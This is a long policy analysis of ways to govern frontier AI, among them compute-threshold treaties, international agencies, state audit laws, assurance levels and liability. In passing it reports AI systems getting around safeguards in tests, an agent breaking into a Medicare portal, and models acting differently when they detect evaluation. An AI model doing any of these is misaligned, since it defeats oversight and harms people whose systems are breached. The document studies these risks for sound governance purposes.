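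The two approaches differ mainly in when a state agrees to painful restrictions. A conditional treaty requires that agreement early, while the losses are still hypothetical and no particular company stands to bear them. But a government that has agreed in advance to stop its own developers will care a great deal about who decides whether the condition has been met, and on what evidence. Negotiators would probably spend most of their time on those questions.

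### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, end their review by proposing a treaty of this kind. It would place a model under oversight when its training passes a compute threshold, and would require the developer to stop if the overseers then find the risk unacceptable.

The paper leaves the threshold open. The international proposals it reviews would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶, so the highest number is 100,000 times the lowest. The AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold and revise it as algorithms improve. They could also add other measures to it.

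Once a model passes the threshold, several duties begin:

- The institutes, or other public bodies, test the model during development at intervals they approve, with some access to its inner workings.
- Auditors, who could be accredited private firms, examine the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
- The institutes may also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated level.

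Two further duties help governments find the models. Cloud companies must identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses. States must monitor the supply of chips through sales records, customs data, satellite images and, where necessary, inspections.

If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, from misuse, loss of control or some other malfunction, the states must ensure that its development is paused. Unlike MIRI's draft, the treaty sets no upper limit on training, so a developer that keeps satisfying the institutes can train a model of any size. It also makes no exception for an international laboratory, which several earlier proposals would have allowed to build models that companies could not.

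The paper's wording doesn't settle who has the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive, as they often will be. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but it then says that states must act if the institutes determine that a model does pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If the institutes carry the burden, a model with unclear results goes ahead. If the developer carries it, an institute that takes its job seriously might approve very little, and the treaty would come close to the ban its supporters think states won't sign.

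Researchers disagree about whether developers should have to prove that a model is safe or governments should have to prove that it is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as in other high-risk industries, though they accept that nobody can yet explain how a large model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and recommends designing tests that would persuade a sceptical politician. His example is a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A model's good answers to biology questions don't show that they could, and a government that halted a multi-billion-dollar project on such evidence could expect strong opposition.

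Another difficulty is that the institutes belong to governments. The most revealing tests need security-cleared staff and access to a model's weights, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. The American institute would then be judging American companies, and a finding against them would hurt the American economy. The proposal does not settle what happens if one institute clears a model and another objects. When the paper appeared in 2025, China had no official national institute, and five organisations shared the work.

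Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of what the treaty would add. If the treaty had been in force and the model's training had passed the threshold, a public institute would have been examining the model before Anthropic announced it and would have seen for itself that it could find software flaws. A finding of unacceptable risk would have obliged the United States to make Anthropic stop, and the same rule would have covered any rival with a comparable model. Yet the institutes might well have let the work continue, since the same ability helps defenders repair their software and the proposal leaves the institutes to decide what counts as "unacceptable".

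The treaty is modest only in that it stops nothing on the day it takes effect. It needs both the United States and China to be effective, would ideally cover military models too, and involves outsiders looking inside models that companies guard closely. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that public and political attitudes to risk may have to change first, and that people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm. They therefore want compulsory incident reporting, security audits and the rules for cloud companies to begin now, because a government can introduce all three at home without waiting for other countries.

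### From shared tests to trial inspections

Governments could also reach a strong treaty by building habits of cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a five-phase route to an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Government institutes run their first evaluations of frontier models, then develop the network that links them. Governments work out common safeguards at the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Monitoring of countries' compliance with the safeguards follows, and then trial audits and inspections of data centres. The finished agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as check on its members, much as the IAEA both supports civilian nuclear power and inspects it.

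A treaty that starts modestly and tightens later never requires countries to take a large step on trust alone. National officials who already test models can compare methods before anyone asks them to admit a foreign inspector. Belfield also expects each step to create pressure for the next, because countries that follow the rules will want to close loopholes and stop others from free-riding.

To give countries a reason to join, Belfield would add a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This is plausible because few companies make these chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three suppliers worldwide, while each sensitive good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists has between 6 and 59. Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need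 enormous data centres. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need, withholding chips would achieve much less.

Governments have taken the first two steps. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and the network of institutes exists, though it has dropped the word "safety" from its name. The third step is loosely under way, in that leaders keep meeting and issuing declarations. No international body has begun to monitor compliance.

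The plan treats domestic rules as its foundation, but these can be reversed. One of the most important in 2024 was President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The reversal weakens the idea that each step leads naturally to the next, though it strengthens the case for a treaty. A president can cancel an order immediately but would normally have to give notice to leave a treaty.

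Pace is a more serious worry. Belfield says the new institutions may take years or decades to build, and notes that the nuclear regime took decades. Even if the trend METR reported in November slowed considerably, an agency that began trial inspections in the 2030s would be inspecting systems very different from the ones its founders had in mind.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Governments are reluctant to accept foreign inspectors inside a company's laboratory, partly because the inspectors may pass secrets to their own countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes avoiding most such inspections by checking governments instead. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify each jurisdiction whose laws and regulators meet them. Companies would deal mainly with their own national regulator. A jurisdiction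 without the expertise could ask the organization to monitor its companies as a service.

Suppose a country requires its developers to test models for dangerous abilities but never checks whether they do. The organisation's assessors would find that the regulator was not enforcing the requirement, and the country would lose its certificate. Other members would then refuse to import products that contain the country's AI, and could stop selling it advanced chips. Members would impose these restrictions under their own laws, so the organisation would need no power to punish anyone.

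In many agreements, each member hopes the others will punish a cheat so that it doesn't have to. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that continued to buy from an uncertified neighbour would risk losing its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

The idea has working precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States does not let airlines from poorly supervised countries add new American routes. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Listed countries often change their laws because foreign banks become wary of them, even though the standards are not a treaty.

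These arrangements work best on countries that would lose more from being shut out of the market than the members would lose by excluding them, which makes the United States and China the hard cases. If the United States failed to qualify, the members would have to choose between giving up American AI and ignoring their own rule, and most would probably ignore it. Tracing the AI in a product is also harder than checking which airline owns a plane. A car might contain no AI and still come from a factory that runs software written by a model from an uncertified country.

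The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, because its authors expect progress there to be slower and more difficult and hope civilian rules will serve as a testing ground. That was a reasonable start in 2023, but a model trained for office work can also plan a cyberattack. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Under this exemption, a state could move its riskiest project under military authority and keep its certificate.

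This is the easiest of the three proposals to start with few members. Trager and colleagues propose that a summit set milestones and settle the organisation's structure within six months, leaving the standards for later. Meanwhile, a smaller group of states would consider going first.

### What states have adopted

The only binding treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Israel, Canada and Japan were among the early signatories.

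The convention applies in full to what public authorities do with AI and to what companies do on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI activities, but can do so either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

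For capability warnings, the exemption for research matters most. Developers usually discover dangerous abilities while training or testing a model, before outsiders can use it, and the convention generally does not apply at that stage. It sets no compute threshold and gives nobody the power to halt a training run. Its closest provision requires each party to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban.

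The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. That requirement is low compared with the 65 ratifications needed for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a year after the AI convention opened for signature, it had more than a dozen signatories and still had not met the requirement, so its duties did not yet bind any of them.

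Governments moved faster in the autumn of 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a non-binding call for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). One of the reasons given in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is that AI systems have recently got around the safeguards in tests.

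The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed that day, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Britain, Japan and other governments joined the call soon afterwards. By November 23, Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

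In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A company that already chooses its evaluators and limits what they see could sign without changing anything. The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms for stopping models within their control, including during training and internal use, which would cover an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

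The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This repeats existing law in countries with demanding standards and has no effect in countries without any. They see value in sharing incident information promptly and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No commitment has a deadline, and the text contains no penalties or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power.

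The Paris Call is not binding. Companies signed it alongside presidents, a sign that it is a political declaration, since companies cannot be parties to a treaty. Its inconsistent wording is another sign. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" in the list of matters on which the signatories want immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out. Treaty negotiators settle on one authentic text before anyone signs, and they would have had reason to argue for days over that word.

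The Paris text lists the September call among the efforts it builds on, but within seven weeks "mandatory" testing had become testing "where appropriate". The companies' presence is the most likely reason. Supporters of modest agreements would say that a softer promise from OpenAI and Anthropic is worth more than a hard demand addressed to them, but the testing language still weakened instead of tightening.

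Two weeks later, the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to take part, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year.

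That is also not binding, and it isn't yet a mandate to negotiate. A secretary-general can ask for talks, but the member states have to open them, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The word "framework" does not commit anyone to a treaty either. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South.

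Small countries at Bridgetown wanted something more concrete. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wants that power to be "a condition of the sale". Macron argued for making acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of market access. Both ideas resemble the reasoning behind jurisdictional certification, and both would work only if enough buyers insisted on them at the same time.

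### Do modest treaties get stronger?

Critics of this approach say that modest treaties do not get stronger over time, and they have good examples. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own climate target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent since 1990. Parties to the UN convention on inhumane weapons, which was designed to be expanded through protocols, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but in November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to launch negotiations on a binding instrument. A weak agreement can also do harm if it lets governments say they have dealt with the problem.

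Supporters of a modest first treaty usually cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases by about the end of the century. By 1992, the parties had agreed to end almost all production of these gases by 1996. They had planned for this in the original text, which required them to review the controls against new scientific evidence at least every four years and let them tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by vote. These "adjustments" took effect after six months without new ratification and bound every party, including those that had voted against them.

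Only the protocol's numerical limits were weak. From the start, those limits were binding, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and included a fast way to change the limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985, the framework convention to which the protocol belongs, was far more modest and contained no cuts. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study of treaties in general by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and have enforcement mechanisms.

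By this standard, the AI texts of 2024 to 2026 look much more like the Vienna Convention. The Paris Call has no limits to tighten. The Council of Europe's convention provides for regular meetings of its parties, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The reply therefore supports the kind of modest treaty that has a binding numerical limit and a quick way to change it, and states have not adopted one for AI.

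A compute threshold would suit the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure fairly well because it is a number, like the Protocol's figures for chemicals. The parties could start with a generous threshold and vote to lower it as algorithms improve. Montreal's parties could adjust the figures for chemicals already on the list, but adding a new chemical required an amendment that each state had to ratify. Similarly, lowering the training threshold in an AI treaty would be an adjustment, but extending the rules to research or the everyday running of models would need every state's consent again. Recent progress makes those extensions the most urgent.

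The great powers would also have to accept being outvoted. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators made this easier to accept by requiring that the two-thirds majority for an adjustment also represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty that counted computing capacity in the same way would probably give the United States a veto over every change.

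## The case for national rules and independent auditors first

Some people would start with national law partly because it is faster. A country can regulate developers on its own territory without waiting for other governments to agree. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier AI law in May 2026 and the governor signed it in July, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years just to get from signature to entry into force. Supporters of this approach also think national law would give a treaty things it needs, such as tested standards and auditors who are familiar with developers' records.

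In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) sees no path to a global agreement at present, but thinks narrow windows for one may open later. He argues that the United States would be best placed to use such a window if it already had rules at home that demonstrably worked and that other countries could copy. MIRI also expects a sudden opening, but wants a treaty text ready for it.

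Uncertainty about the risks is another reason to start with domestic rules. Rules that come too early may lock in policies that don't work, and rules that come too late leave people unprotected. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to avoid both problems. The law lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies some power to check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to improve the rules. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California still has to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

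### From a legal duty to a blocked release

The approach has five steps, each depending on the one before. First, a statute gives the developer a duty, such as finding out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Second, because a developer could interpret that duty in many ways, a technical standard must set which tests count and what result is too dangerous. Third, an independent auditor checks whether the developer met the standard. Fourth, the auditor reports to a regulator. Fifth, if the findings are serious enough, the regulator can delay or block the release.

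Anthropic did most of this alone when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. Supporters of national rules want the same outcome even when a company's managers would prefer to release the model.

Outside standards, audits and enforcement powers depend on one another. Without an outside standard, an auditor can only compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own promises. If nobody has the power to block a release, a regulator that learns a model is dangerous may be able to do little except publicise the danger. Standards are the least developed of these. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

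### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, California in September 2025 and New York in December. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. The law's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. These developers must publish a framework that sets out how they assess risk, and disclose their risk assessments before deploying a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

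Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Its law makes large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

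California has since passed two laws about auditors, but neither makes a frontier developer hire one. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations under a framework that the office of its sponsor, Sen. McNerney, describes as voluntary. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Under an earlier version of SB 813, a new state commission would have written both minimum requirements and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version has a state agency convene working groups instead.

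In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own published framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. This is a serious weakness, though publication helps somewhat because outsiders can compare companies' promises. None of the three laws requires a regulator's approval before a release, so a developer that passed its audit with a weak framework could go ahead with the release.

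The audits are also some way off. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit duty begins a year later, almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If models' time horizons keep doubling at the rate METR reported in November, they will grow about thirtyfold in that period. The delay is understandable, because few people are qualified to do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) says the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Domestic law is faster than a treaty, but audits, the hardest part of it, still take years to put in place.

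Supporters of starting with national rules disagree about how much an audit adds. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the details that matter are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. The Medicare breach supports their point, since even a prompt report would have been OpenAI's own account.

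### Proposals in Washington

The state laws could become a national standard by default. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds their definitions and enforcement nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI supports building on them, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI also wants a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the company published a blueprint for one on June 2, 2026, the day after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order set up only voluntary federal reviews of new models. In September, when California's auditing bills became law, OpenAI called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

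The most detailed congressional text is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the draft builds on Illinois's audit requirement and expands it considerably for large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If Congress passed it in 2027, the suspension would still be in force when the Illinois audits were due to begin, so the federal audits would have to be ready by then to replace them. The Institute for Law and AI judged the draft the best federal attempt so far but did not expect it to become law in its current form.

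In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for the governance functions that any federal bill should include. The blueprint says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A federal law that stated the criteria would limit a power the executive already uses.

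Anthropic's draft bill defines such limits narrowly. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) summarises an account of the bill that Politico obtained in October. The government could seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to result from the model creating or releasing a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack.

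The bill covers most of the steps from a capability warning to action. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model under this framework, which would also preempt some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

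Under such a bill, a company could predict when the government might act, which it could not do in the summer of 2026. But the definition is narrow. Forecasts would rarely show that a harm is imminent, even when the trend is worrying. The 72 hours also start late. An evaluator who saw something alarming in the second week of a three-month assessment would apparently have no duty to report it until the assessment was over. The three routes to harm also do not include AI that speeds up AI research, which was the main worry of the employees who signed the July statement. In June, Anthropic had listed dangerous automated research among the risks that should bring stricter oversight, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026).

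In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It acknowledged that training a dangerous model may come to require less computing, and suggested that a capability-based threshold might make sense later.

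None of these proposals has become law. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that congressional sources described a different bill, by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The three senators then came close to proposing it, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. The Carnegie report, published on November 10, still treated federal policy as something for the future.

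### What an auditor sees at each level of assurance

An audit can mean anything from three weeks of testing to permanent surveillance. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how far to rely on a result. The figures below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
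| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer has secretly trained a second, more capable model and wants to hide it from the auditor.

At level 1, the auditor sends questions to the declared model much as a customer would, but can test several versions of it and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies an organisation chart, written statements about its training and interviews with a few key people. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but takes the company's word for nearly everything else and does not find the second model.

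A level 2 auditor sees part of the model's inner workings, samples of the training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and internal documents such as unredacted safety cases. The auditor also questions staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and confirms that the model on public sale is the one being examined. This is enough to catch a company that was careless or reported only its best results. The auditor would probably still miss the hidden model, because audits at this level assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying.

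Level 3 removes the need for most of that trust. The auditor can examine every model in full, along with its training data, and can investigate any system or decision. Automated monitoring tracks the company's computing use, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained use. The developer could hide it only by corrupting the monitoring or colluding with others.

Level 4 assumes that the developer will try that. Several independently selected teams have full access and make unannounced inspections. They can detect any attempt to alter the logs, verify from the chips what has been run on them, and destroy a few chips to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing that the company has not declared. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" and suggest using it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

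In January, Brundage and colleagues described level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible, mainly because the tools are immature. Keeping a reliable account of a company's computing is technically hard. A system that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets has worked with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside commercial use. Level 4 would also need several expert teams independent of one another, and the field has few experts. The dates in the table assume that large investments start soon, and even then Brundage and colleagues label the last two uncertain.

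For now they recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. An Illinois audit that confirmed a company had followed its own release rules would be around level 2. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call what such audits miss the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

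Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposes voluntary audits for developers. A legislature would create a commission to license several private bodies, which would set safety and security standards. A developer that chooses to join would pick one of these bodies, which would audit it every year and certify it if it meets the standard. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the law of private claims for injury and damage, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

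If a criminal used a certified model to empty bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. OpenAI would not be protected in the Medicare breach, because it was running the agent itself and Ball leaves developers liable for their own use of their models. A developer would also lose protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball prefers private bodies to a single regulator because he expects AI to change how regulation works. Competing bodies could try automated monitoring, for example, or specialise in models whose weights anyone can download. He takes much of this from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who proposed a market in licensed private regulators. He also thinks companies would value the certificate because it would help them sell to banks, hospitals and other cautious customers.

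Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if a certifier ignores one client's failings and a major harm follows, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and all its clients would lose their protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

This would work best if the clients were spread over many certifiers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so most of them might well end up with the same certifier. Revocation, which Ball himself calls a blunt instrument, would then expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to revoke the certifier's licence even after serious misconduct.

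### When the audited company picks the auditor

Under Ball's proposal, developers choose their certifier, and in Illinois they hire their own auditor. Anthropic's bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support that condition but consider it insufficient, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They note that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries.

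Defenders of auditing reply that auditors have reputations to protect. Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But the example also shows the limits of this incentive, since the prospect of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the books. Investors lost money in that case, but an AI auditor could make a similar mistake about a biological weapon, and its later bankruptcy would not help the victims.

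Rules can make an auditor more independent. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. A common rule in other fields treats an auditor as too dependent if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. That rule is harder to copy for AI, because a firm with five frontier developers as equal clients and no other work would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

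The surest remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. For example, a regulator could collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues require outside payment at level 3, and in January they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Illinois law and Anthropic's draft both keep the older model, in which the developer pays. The objection is therefore a good one against the audits legislators have proposed, but not against auditing in general.

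### When a certificate becomes a shield

A certificate might also protect the company more than the public. Ball's plan deliberately protects the company, because that protection persuades developers to join. His exceptions cover the worst conduct but not ordinary carelessness. Suppose a certified developer overlooks a known way around its filters and a criminal uses it. If a court would have called this negligent but not grossly negligent, the victims get nothing from the developer, even though it could have prevented the harm fairly cheaply.

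Ball would reply that the yearly audit should have caught the problem beforehand, and that courts handle this kind of case badly. Companies that provide electricity or telephone lines are not generally liable when customers use these services to commit crimes. Legislators who find that too generous could choose one of his weaker versions. In one, protection stops when damage passes a limit such as $500 million. In another, the court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the victim can try to prove otherwise. That version seems better, since the developer still benefits from a good audit and the victim can challenge a bad one. Ball warns that some companies might then decline to join.

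Even without legal protection, a company can use a favourable audit to reassure customers and politicians long after the model has changed. Brundage and colleagues would make each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrade it automatically when those conditions change. They would also have the auditor state the level of assurance, so that a politician who hears that a company has "passed its audit" could ask whether the auditor spent three weeks on one model or years inside the company.

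### From national audits to a treaty

National rules could spread to other countries. Private auditors can work across borders more easily than governments can, as Ball points out. Governments can also copy one another's laws, as New York and Illinois did with California's. Writing in Just Security in August 2026, Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly presented Canada's new AI strategy as a rule-of-law model with global significance. If several countries came to require similar audits, negotiators could write the common parts into a treaty, and an international organisation could certify countries, as Trager and colleagues propose.

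The auditors who gained experience this way would be useful to a treaty body, and so would their records of past training runs. But the audits feasible today rely on the company being basically honest, whereas a government that gives up an advantage under a treaty has to consider that its rival may cheat. A level 2 audit of OpenAI by an American firm would give Beijing little reassurance, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese audit of DeepSeek. Brundage and colleagues expect that level 4 would need government involvement, and perhaps auditors from more than one country. States would have to negotiate access for such audits with each other, however good their domestic laws were.

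## The case for relying on liability

Audits and treaties depend on someone outside the AI company deciding beforehand what is too dangerous. Some lawyers and economists would leave most of that judgment to the company and make it pay for any harm that follows. Gabriel Weil sets out this view at length in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

Weil, a law professor, points out that a frontier developer keeps the profits from a model while people who never dealt with the company bear much of the risk. Economists usually recommend charging whoever creates such a risk. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because every ton does the same damage and nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular car. Two AI models of the same size, however, can carry very different risks, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers the same amount. When an AI system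 hurts someone, the victim can also often find out which system did it and sue.

The developer also knows the most about its own model. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil doubts that Congress or regulators could write rules that reliably make AI safe, since even the leading companies don't yet know how to do that. A regulator can require only precautions someone has already thought of. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for new ones, and to hold a model back if it finds none.

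### When the harm exceeds the company's wealth

Suppose releasing a model has a probability p of causing harm H, so the expected harm is pH. A developer that must pay for all the harm expects to pay pH, so it will buy any precaution that costs less than the resulting fall in pH. Further spending on safety would cost society more than it saved. The developer therefore takes the right amount of care, and no regulator has to know p or H.

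This fails if the developer is judgment-proof, like the quarry whose blast brought down a dam. If H is larger than the developer's wealth, W, the developer expects to pay only pW. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that such a company may also start something it should not have started. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

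For an illustration with AI, let the chance of a catastrophe be 0.1 percent, the harm $1 trillion and the developer's wealth $100 billion.

Expected harm: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Expected payment: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

Suppose the developer could halve the risk by delaying the release for six months, at a cost of $200 million. The delay would reduce expected harm by $500 million but would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $50 million. A developer that cared only about money would release the model now. It would do the same if the catastrophe were ten times as large, because its expected liability would still be $100 million.

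If a catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, nobody could sue. In 2024 Anthropic urged California lawmakers to rely on deterrence by "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replies that such liability cannot deter extinction, a risk that Anthropic's chief executive has warned about.

### Charging for near misses

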